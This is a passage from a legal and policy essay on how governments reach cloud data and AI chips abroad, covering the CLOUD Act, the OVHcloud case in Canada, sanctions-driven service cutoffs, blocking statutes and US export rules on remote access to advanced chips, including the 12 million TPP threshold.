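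A provider cannot refuse a European order on the ground that the data is stored outside Europe. Providers that offer services in the EU must name an office or representative there to receive orders, so courts don't have to decide whether a foreign company is present. A provider that would break non-European law by complying can file an objection, and if the prosecutor maintains the order, a court weighs the two countries' interests. The objection can rest on any non-European country's law, so the European procedure is more generous to providers than the American one in this respect.

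The definition of a covered provider could leave out some providers of AI compute. The rules apply to a service that processes customers' data if storage is "a defining component" of it. Ordinary cloud storage clearly qualifies, but a firm that rents bare chips by the hour and wipes them afterwards could argue that its service does not.

### OVHcloud between a Canadian court and French law

Canada has gone further without any agreement. On 19 April 2024 a court in Ontario ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give federal police the subscriber details and metadata linked to four IP addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police did not ask for the contents of any communication.

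The parent company said that it had no operations in Canada and that French law forbade it to comply. A 1968 French statute bars companies from giving certain economic information to foreign authorities outside official channels. Offenders face up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The French economy ministry confirmed in two letters that the statute applied, and the justice ministry promised to speed up a request under the treaty between the two countries. OVHcloud had already preserved the data.

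In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who handles police demands for data, explains her reasoning. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because OVHcloud ran data centres there and presented itself online as one global business. The Canadian subsidiary had helped police with a German address before, so she accepted that it had some control over data abroad. She gave the French statute little weight because France rarely enforced it. She also considered the treaty optional and found that the national security interest outweighed comity.

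The lawyer thinks that almost every step was wrong. The doctrine of virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, which had told police that it would obey an order if they obtained one. A later Alberta case concerned data that Facebook had already supplied, and the accused, rather than Facebook, challenged the order, as the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains. Neither case involved a foreign company that refused to comply, as OVHcloud had. The lawyer also warns that if courts treat voluntary help as proof of control, a careful subsidiary will stop helping.

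His point about the precedents is strong, but his claim that the parent was outside Canada's power is weaker in practice, because OVHcloud has two data centres in Canada and a subsidiary that Canada can punish. On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply and with obstructing justice, and said it would contest the charges. By then more than two years had passed since the order, and French officials had indicated that they could process a treaty request within weeks.

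Other countries claim comparable powers. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* compares the American statute with the Canadian cases, the EU rules and a British law on overseas production orders. But the United States can use such orders on far more data because so many large providers are American.

### Orders to stop serving a customer

A provider can do more immediate harm by cutting a customer off. In the best-documented recent case, an American provider cut off a customer in India after Europe imposed sanctions.

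On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, a private Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds about 49%. Microsoft suspended its services a few days later. Nayara lost access to email, its own data and software tools for which it had paid, although, according to S&P Global, it ran about 8% of India's refining capacity. (It also had to reduce output at its refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.)

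No public order required Microsoft to do this. EU sanctions bind European companies and business done at least partly in the EU, and India does not recognise them. Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction. ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025) reports that Microsoft restored all services just before the hearing on 30 July. Microsoft was also talking to the EU about keeping the service going, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

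Microsoft had already restored Nayara's service when the Indian court closed the case, so it sets a weak precedent on whether foreign sanctions excuse a provider that breaks an Indian contract. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) nevertheless describes the outcome as a ruling for Nayara, and Nayara credited the court's intervention. The case is better evidence of bargaining power, because Microsoft has a large business in India and the threat of a local injunction was apparently enough to get the service restored.

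Accounts differ on what happened in the other well-known case. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, over the court's investigations of US and Israeli nationals. The sanctions forbid US companies to provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, but also that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

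The two versions overlap more than the headlines suggested, since Khan lost his Microsoft account but the ICC kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the ICC's own administrators disconnected him, but the legal pressure came from Washington either way. No court ruled on the email account, and the ICC's immunity would not have helped much, because it protects the ICC from Dutch officials and judges but does not oblige an American supplier to keep supplying it. The ICC instead decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

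### Laws that forbid a company to obey

A state that objects to foreign orders can make it illegal to obey them. The EU has partly done this for personal data in article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). European authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign court's demand for such data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Companies can still rely on the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, but one that sends data without a valid ground risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to protect non-personal data in Europe from foreign government access that would conflict with European law. Such data could include the weights of an AI model, the numbers that encode what it learned in training.

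The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, unless the European Commission gives permission. It grew out of earlier disputes, such as the one in 1982 when the US government tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

The leading case on the statute concerns a communications provider, Telekom Deutschland, which supplied phone and internet lines to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In November 2018, just after the United States restored its Iran sanctions, Telekom ended the contracts without giving reasons. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued in Hamburg, and the German court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

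In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court held that the ban applies even if no US official has contacted the company. A company may normally end a contract without explanation. But if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with a listed US law, it must prove that it had another reason, and a national court can declare the termination void. But the national court must first consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses, and whether the company had asked the Commission for permission. A provider with a large American business can therefore argue that obeying the ban would cost it too much, even though the statute was meant to counter that kind of pressure.

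China's rules are broader. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, and China's personal data law has a similar article. Commerce ministry rules from the same year require Chinese companies to report foreign measures that wrongly restrict their dealings with other countries. The ministry can then forbid compliance with those measures, and a Chinese company harmed by someone's compliance can sue for compensation. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, allows similar suits.

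China has since added to these laws. Regulations of March 2025 on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law list further countermeasures, including limits on sending data from China to foreign organisations targeted under the law. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, extend liability to a wider range of foreign conduct that endangers China's networks.

Such laws have a poor record of stopping foreign courts. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the French blocking statute did not prevent American judges from ordering a French company to produce evidence. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day on three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in an investigation of North Korean financing. The banks said that Chinese law required the US to request the records through the treaty between the two countries, but the courts found that China had seldom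 answered such requests usefully. OVHcloud also lost, even though France's promise of quick help made its case stronger than the banks'.

The size of the penalties probably matters more to a company than the legal theory. A company fined $25,000 a day, as the Bank of Nova Scotia was, would owe more than France's maximum fine of €90,000 in under a week. A GDPR fine of 4% of turnover could be many times larger than most contempt fines. Foreign judges will take a government's law seriously only if the government is willing to enforce it.

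A government can also bargain by withholding cooperation, as in BSIA's proposal that Canada suspend its talks with Washington (*Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, Balsillie Papers, 2026). The EU has used access to its market as leverage. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) describes the conditions behind Canada's digital deal with the EU, under which Canadian police and security agencies would not use powers over cloud providers that conflict with European rules on government access. Geist also explains that Bill C-22, which Canada is considering, would let Canadian courts authorise police to request subscriber information directly from foreign platforms.

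In a memo of 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to contest foreign objections to the CLOUD Act in talks by 19 December, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes (2026). France and the EU are considering more protection against foreign demands. The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that both Asia and Europe are preparing to rely less on US clouds.

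### Keys, subsidiaries and local owners

Customers can try to leave the provider with nothing useful to hand over, for example by encrypting their data and keeping the keys. This works well for stored files, because a provider that receives an order can produce only scrambled text. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data, and agreements made under it are not allowed to create such a duty. Daskal notes, though, that Britain used its agreement to support a demand that Apple make encrypted data accessible, and she wants Congress to prohibit this.

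An AI model is harder to protect while it is running than while it is stored, because a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. Nvidia's recent chips offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data whenever it is outside a protected area of the hardware, so that even the operator should be unable to read it. The customer still has to trust the chip maker's design, and the operator still has physical access to the machines. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from Intel and AMD processors with similar protections. The attack also undermined Nvidia's protections.

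Encryption keys also don't protect the operator's billing, usage and power records, which may be more useful than the code to a government that wants to find a large training run. Nor does encryption prevent the operator from complying with an order to cut off the customer's service.

A separate local subsidiary gives less protection than it seems to. A US court can order a parent to obtain records from a company it controls, and Canadian courts have applied the same reasoning to Toronto-Dominion Bank and its foreign subsidiary. OVHcloud's case ran in the other direction, from a Canadian subsidiary to its parent, which is why the Ontario ruling on control is so contested. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) reports on a buyer's guide that graded 40 offerings from seven very large cloud companies, none of which had an answer to the CLOUD Act. Where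 staff work can matter as much as company law. The analyst behind the guide points out that an alarm at a German data centre may go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad.

A stronger version puts a local company in charge of the American technology. From 2015 Microsoft offered a German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data, but Microsoft stopped taking new customers for it in 2018. In France, S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, now runs Google's cloud software in its own data centres. It received France's strictest security certificate in December 2025, which limits any single non-European shareholder to 24% of the provider and all of them together to 39%. If Google's staff really have no access to customers' data, Google cannot hand it over. But S3NS still needs updates from Google, and the US government could forbid Google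 to supply them.

The last option is to use a provider with local owners and local software. In April 2026 the EU institutions chose a consortium that includes OVHcloud for their sovereign cloud, and a speaker at a 2026 hearing of the French Assemblée nationale welcomed the national health data platform's decision to use the French provider Scaleway. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would reserve some sensitive public work for such providers. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), no US provider could legally meet the act's standards. Yet three months after the EU institutions' choice, OVHcloud was facing charges in Canada. Its European ownership kept it out of the cases where the CLOUD Act applies most easily, but could not protect it from the courts of another country where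 it did business.

| Arrangement | US order to hand over data | US order to stop service |
|---|---|---|
| US company runs the site directly | Works | Works |
| Local subsidiary of a US company | Usually works, through the parent | Works if the subsidiary needs the parent's staff or software |
| Customer alone holds the keys | Yields billing and usage records, but only encrypted content | Works |
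| Local company runs US cloud software | Fails if the US company has no access | Can end updates and support; the machines may run on for a time |
| Local company, local software | Fails unless the company has business in the United States | Same, apart from US rules on the chips |

### What Washington could order in Johor

Suppose US prosecutors suspect that the Johor tenant is training a model on stolen American code. They could order the US cloud firm to preserve the tenant's files at once and then, with a warrant, to produce them. The firm's engineers could copy the files without leaving Seattle. Prosecutors could get the usage logs with a court order and the payment records with a subpoena. They could not use these powers to order the firm to stop the training run or delete the model, because the CLOUD Act covers only preservation, backup and disclosure.

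The government would more likely stop the run by putting the tenant or its parent in Shenzhen on a sanctions list. US companies would then have to stop serving the tenant. Most US sanctions programmes do not directly bind a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary (those on Iran and Cuba are exceptions), so the operator's Malaysian company could in theory keep serving the tenant, but it would have to do so without its parent's engineers, software and approval. Few cloud subsidiaries could run a cluster of 2,000 chips that way for long.

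Malaysia would have weak arguments in a US court. It has no agreement under the CLOUD Act, so the operator could not use the motion that the Act provides and would have to argue comity. Malaysia could file a brief, as Ireland did, and point to the legal assistance treaty it has had with the United States since 2009. The operator would also need a Malaysian law that forbids disclosure, but Malaysia apparently has no general blocking statute. Its data protection act limits transfers of personal data, and the number of chips on an invoice would not count as personal data.

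Malaysia could do more at home. A tenant that lost its service could ask a Malaysian court for an injunction, as Nayara did in Delhi, although cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer to comply with sanctions. Parliament could pass a blocking statute, or the government could make cloud operators' licences conditional on reporting foreign orders and giving notice before cutting anyone off. An operator that earns most of its revenue in the United States would probably still obey Washington and pay a Malaysian fine, but it would have more reason to hesitate if the penalty were the loss of its licence in Johor.

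## Regulating the chips wherever they are

A court order to a cloud company works only if the company has something to lose in the country that issues it. A US court may be unable to enforce an order against YTL's AI cloud in Johor, but that cloud runs on Nvidia systems, and the United States claims that its export law still applies to the chips in them after they leave the factory and change hands. On this view, a Malaysian company can need US permission before it lets a customer in Singapore use a server in Malaysia.

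The United States combines several rules to claim control over chips abroad. US goods keep their US origin after resale, and goods made elsewhere can fall under US law because US technology or tools were used to make them. Who needs a licence then depends on where the user's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. European governments rejected an early version of this reasoning more than forty years ago.

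### The pipeline dispute of 1982

After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and restricted US exports of oil and gas equipment to it. The restrictions were aimed largely at a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended them to equipment made by US companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees. The order applied even to contracts that European firms had already signed. It covered Dresser France, which made compressors for the pipeline and belonged to a company in Dallas, and John Brown, a British engineering firm with no American parent that built turbines to General Electric's designs.

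The European Community protested in August that the order violated international law. It argued in legal comments that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that no known rule let a state govern people abroad because of the goods they held. Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid four companies to comply. France ordered Dresser France to deliver its compressors, and the company did. The US Commerce Department then cut the company off from American goods and technology, a penalty it could apply from Washington.

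A Dutch court soon had to decide whether the American order excused a company from its contract. Sensor Nederland had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground, for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor, whose parent company was in Houston, argued that the US ban prevented delivery. On 17 September 1982 the president of the district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver anyway. He held that Sensor was Dutch because it was incorporated and had its seat in the Netherlands, so the United States could not rely on the nationality principle. He also found that neither the protective principle nor the effects principle covered the sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union by a non-American exporter.

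*Sensor* is a first-instance judgment in urgent proceedings. It is good authority against treating a subsidiary as American merely because its parent is, but the geophones did not come from the United States, so the judgment did not settle what a state may do about goods that came from its own territory.

Reagan lifted the restrictions on 13 November 1982. He cited a new understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, although France denied having agreed to one. Neither side gave up its legal position. The United States has since built a much larger system of controls on the claim Europe rejected, that US jurisdiction extends to foreign goods made with American technology.

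### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

Nvidia designs the B200 in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. The finished chip can go from Taiwan to a server assembler and then to Johor without entering the United States. The United States claims jurisdiction over it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with US technology or tools.

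The rule covers an AI chip only if it is powerful enough to appear on the US control list. The chip must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major piece of equipment is itself a product of US technology. TSMC's plants use machines from the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers depend heavily on US design software. The designer's nationality therefore makes little difference, and an advanced chip from a British company would fall under the rule as Nvidia's do.

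The United States has had rules of this kind since 1959, but they mattered little to the chip industry until 2020, when BIS aimed a version at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue the year before. Seagate, a US maker of hard drives, kept selling to Huawei based on its own reading of the rule. In April 2023, Seagate and its Singapore subsidiary agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives.

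The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in October 2022 and widened it repeatedly. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries, because the Dutch and Japanese, the two main foreign suppliers, had adopted their own controls. The exemption suggests that BIS uses the rule partly to bargain with other governments.

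The chip version now applies to destinations worldwide. The November 2026 rule kept this reach while repealing most of the regulation that had created it, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development.

### The customer's headquarters, and the quotas that never came into force

A chip's technology brings it under US law, but a sale requires a licence only if there is also a reason to restrict the customer. Often that reason is the customer's ultimate parent, under a test introduced in 2023. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this test also requires a licence for sales to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. But the group could still rent chips. If a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners bought 2,000 B200s and rented them all to the group, the test did not restrict the purchase, because the buyer had no Chinese parent, and the rules as usually read did not restrict the rental.

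The Biden administration tried to control the total number of chips in each country instead. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put close allies in a first tier with few restrictions, China and other embargoed countries in a third, and everyone else, including Malaysia, in between. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota for each middle-tier country as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its quota by making security commitments to Washington. The Johor cluster, at 72 million TPP, would have used about 9% of Malaysia's basic quota.

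The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations had an exception for small buyers. A single recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual licence, which is about 1,700 H100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded Blackwell. Companies headquartered in China, or with a parent there, could not use the exception. The administration that took office in January 2025 never enforced the quotas. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw them and did so formally in November 2026.

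Meanwhile, the US has loosened its policy on some chip sales to China itself. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets exporters apply to sell certain chips there if their total shipments to China and Macau are no more than half of what they ship to US customers for use in the United States. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy an older Nvidia chip with a licence while US law restricts what it can rent in Johor.

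### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the rental rule. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule took effect on publication. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual prior notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

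The central provision, section 744.24 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the person doing so has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give certain customers a "significant" volume of computing power, meaning more than 12 million TPP. These customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. The provision covers data centres "wherever located", including those in Johor, Osaka and Frankfurt, contrary to Johnson's description of it as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

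Under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Suppose a server maker sold 2,000 B200s to a new Malaysian company while a Shenzhen group, its only customer, was negotiating the lease. The server maker would have trouble claiming ignorance. If the Malaysian company already had dozens of local tenants and signed the Shenzhen group a year after the sale, the server maker would probably be safe.

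The rule deals with that later change separately. US law can treat a change of use or user within one country as an in-country transfer, even if the hardware doesn't move. If a data centre starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese-headquartered customers after the original export, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this person need not have taken part in the original sale. Both direct and indirect access count, so a Malaysian-owned tenant that sublet 500 of the Johor chips to a Chinese group would pass on 18 million TPP and could need a licence itself.

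Foreign goods that merely contain controlled US parts normally fall under US export law only if those parts exceed a set share of the goods' value, often 25%. The new rule removes this threshold when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. In that case, a company could not take the chips out of US control by building them into an expensive Malaysian-made system.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. This can reduce the amount that counts towards the threshold, but it also makes a large cloud less flexible and therefore less efficient.

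BIS makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, reasoning that they do not pose the same national security threat. The exception is useful to companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese group behind TikTok, but it is hard to police. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and the invoice may look identical. An operator would have to examine the workload or rely on the customer's word to decide whether the exception applied.

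Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which means BIS could stop a Malaysian operator, for example, from buying the next generation of chips. These restrictions are separate from the penalties for exporting without a licence, which can include prison.

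The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations for which exporters need a licence regardless of the customer, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more. US-headquartered groups have an exemption that depends on reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The operator at Johor could use it for its own purchases, but the Singapore company that owns the servers could not claim it itself because its parent is Japanese. The US operator would still need a licence to supply more than 12 million TPP to the Shenzhen group, because the exemption covers the destination requirement and not the rental rule.

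Commerce also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, require new chip licences or downgrade their status under US export law. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could go on the Entity List or face a temporary ban on receiving US exports.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

Chips usually run faster at lower precision, so the TPP formula multiplies speed by bit length to let regulators compare speeds quoted at different precisions. The calculation uses the highest result and ignores the extra speed that makers advertise for "sparse" data (data with many zeros).

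An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on ordinary data, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion, and 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile instruct licence applicants to add up the TPP of the individual chips. The threshold therefore works out as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H100s are just over it.
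- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 333 B200s are just under it and 334 are over.

This threshold is low for frontier AI developers but high for most other customers. Running for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly twice that to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A company could not train a leading 2026 model on such a cluster in any reasonable time, but it could fine-tune a strong model or serve one to many users.

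Two rentals reported in 2025 would have been far over the limit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Aivres, a US server company partly owned by China's Inspur, had sold the servers to the Indonesian telecoms group Indosat for about $100 million. INF Tech denied doing military research and said it followed US export rules. In December the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent had access, through an intermediary, to much of a Japanese company's cluster of about 15,000 B200 chips in Osaka.

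*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a larger case on American soil. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000) from US cloud providers.

| Cluster | Chips | Total at 36,000 TPP a chip | Multiple of the threshold | Location covered by the rental rule? |
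|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor (hypothetical) | 2,000 | 72 million | 6 | Yes |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | about 2,300 | about 83 million | 7 | Yes |
| Osaka site used by Tencent | about 15,000 | 540 million | 45 | Yes |
| ByteDance, United States (estimate) | about 60,000 | about 2.2 billion | 180 | No |

The Osaka total covers the whole site, but Tencent would exceed the threshold with little more than 2% of it. Japan is not among the five added countries, so the site's operator can generally buy chips without a destination licence, but the rental rule still applies because of the tenant. INF Tech's arrangement is subject to both the destination licence requirement and the rental rule. Any of these tenants could try to use the recommender exception, which is most plausible for ByteDance and Tencent and least plausible for a company that develops AI models.

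The United States has the most power over the ByteDance chips because its agents can enter the building. But the rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips that stay in Virginia. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that US sites provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home.

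### Whether renting was ever an export

For most of the cloud era, BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a customer who sends in a calculation and gets back the answer never receives the machine, so nothing is exported unless the customer also receives controlled software or technology.

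The new rule narrows that position without abandoning it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the rule's wording is more cautious. It requires a licence for the shipment or transfer of the chip because of the planned rental. This probably reflects the 2018 statute, which, as BIS notes in another rule, authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. The statute does not list remote access.

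The claim of jurisdiction is most doubtful when the chips are already in place and only the tenant changes. BIS held in 2009 that renting does not transfer the chip to the customer, so it is not obvious why taking on a Chinese tenant would. BIS can answer that the statute lets it control end uses, and that the chip's use has changed even if its possessor has not. That answer is plausible when one tenant takes a whole cluster for years, but harder to defend for a cloud whose customers change by the hour.

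The rule also raises doubts about whether rentals before November 2026 were legal. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required a licence to export or transfer advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China. If "for" includes tenants, some operators had been breaking the law for years. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

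An operator accused of past violations could draw good arguments from the 2009 and 2014 opinions and from BIS guidance of May 2025. In that guidance, BIS warned cloud providers about customers headquartered in China mainly where the provider knew that a model would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. Such a warning would have made little sense if every large rental already needed a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", according to Rogelberg. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, but Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department had none.

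BIS would have its strongest case against an operator that bought an entire cluster for one Chinese group and gave that group exclusive use for the life of the chips. The opinions concerned computing as a service, and an official could argue that such a lease was effectively a sale. The dispute may not reach a judge soon, because the 2018 statute exempts export controls from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a US regulation. Companies may have to wait until BIS accuses one of them.

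### The claim under international law

Under the fourth *Restatement*, the United States needs a genuine connection to what it regulates. It clearly has one with Nvidia, with a US server maker and with the US operator in Johor. A connection is harder to establish with a Malaysian operator that owns chips made in Taiwan and wants to rent them to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group.

The best argument for the United States is that a state free to refuse to supply a chip or a chipmaking machine should also be free to supply it on conditions. States may generally decide what leaves their territory, subject to trade treaties, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a US trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. Buyers often accept the conditions in writing. EU sanctions on Russia use a related method. Since 2024 they have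 required European exporters of certain goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts.

Washington can also invoke the protective principle, which lets a state regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security. BIS links large clusters to weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks since BIS began restricting chips. State practice has also shifted since 1982, when France forced Dresser to deliver equipment despite US controls. No European government has done the same with AI chips, and Taipei did not forbid TSMC to comply with US rules when it stopped supplying Huawei.

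However, consent explains the first buyer's duty much better than that of a later buyer, who may have signed nothing. The EU regulates the European exporter and leaves the foreign buyer bound by contract, while the US rule makes the foreign owner or operator directly answerable to BIS.

The link through tools would also give too many states a claim to jurisdiction. Every leading AI chip depends on lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which contain German optics, and Japanese firms supply much of the light-sensitive chemical used in the process. If tools are a genuine connection, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan could all license the rental in Johor, perhaps on conflicting terms. International law has no accepted rule for choosing among them, so the state with the most market power would prevail, which is the inequality raised in the objection from self-determination.

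The protective principle also applies only loosely, since it traditionally covers conduct such as espionage or counterfeiting a state's currency. A licence requirement that starts at 334 chips applies before anyone has done anything threatening, and it treats a Chinese carmaker the same as a military laboratory. The judge in *Sensor* refused to extend the principle to ordinary trade with a rival, though the case concerned geophones, not a technology with direct uses in attack.

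The US claim is therefore strong over US companies, fairly strong over foreign buyers who accepted conditions, and weak over later foreign users whose only link to the United States is the way the chip was made. But even a weak claim can be effective, because the main penalty doesn't require enforcement abroad. If the Malaysian operator ignores BIS, BIS can forbid US companies to supply it and press foreign companies that depend on US technology to cut it off too. The United States probably doesn't need anyone's permission to withhold its own exports, even where its right to give the original order is doubtful.

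### China's version

China made a similar claim in October 2025, when its commerce ministry extended controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking, to certain goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export listed goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making. A Japanese magnet maker, for example, could have needed a Chinese licence to supply a customer in South Korea.

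China's rules closely resembled US law. The value test worked like the US rule on foreign goods with American parts but set a far lower limit, and the technology test copied the foreign direct product rule. China planned to examine applications case by case when the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The rules also covered subsidiaries at least 50% owned by restricted parties, days after BIS had adopted its own 50% rule.

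The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the measures a "global supply-chain power grab". Europe had made a similar objection to the pipeline order. China suspended the measures in November 2025, initially for a year, as part of a truce in which BIS also suspended its ownership rule. Washington cannot easily object to the principle that a state's jurisdiction follows its materials and technology abroad, though it can object that a 0.1% limit is extreme or that rare earths are less dangerous than AI chips.

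### How host states and companies have responded

Most governments in Asia have neither openly defied nor openly accepted American export controls on chips. Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that the country had no legal duty to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate companies that used Singapore to evade them. Prosecutors there had charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use equipment that probably contained Nvidia chips. The charges rested on Singapore's law against deception, so the courts did not have to decide whether American export law applied.

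In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit of its own for the export and transit of US-origin AI chips. Malaysian customs officers can stop a shipment in Johor, which American officers cannot do without Malaysia's consent. The permit doesn't cover renting out chips that stay in place. Similarly, the Netherlands brought two models of ASML's chipmaking machines under Dutch licensing in 2024, so ASML applied to the Dutch government for those licenses instead of the US government. Measures like these give the United States much of what it wants and leave the host state in charge of enforcement.

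Some governments are also hedging between the US and China. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) carries a 9 December headline about Malaysia building two separate sovereign AI systems with American and Chinese technology. A system with Chinese chips would be much harder for Washington to regulate, although the foreign direct product rule could still apply if the chips were made with US tools.

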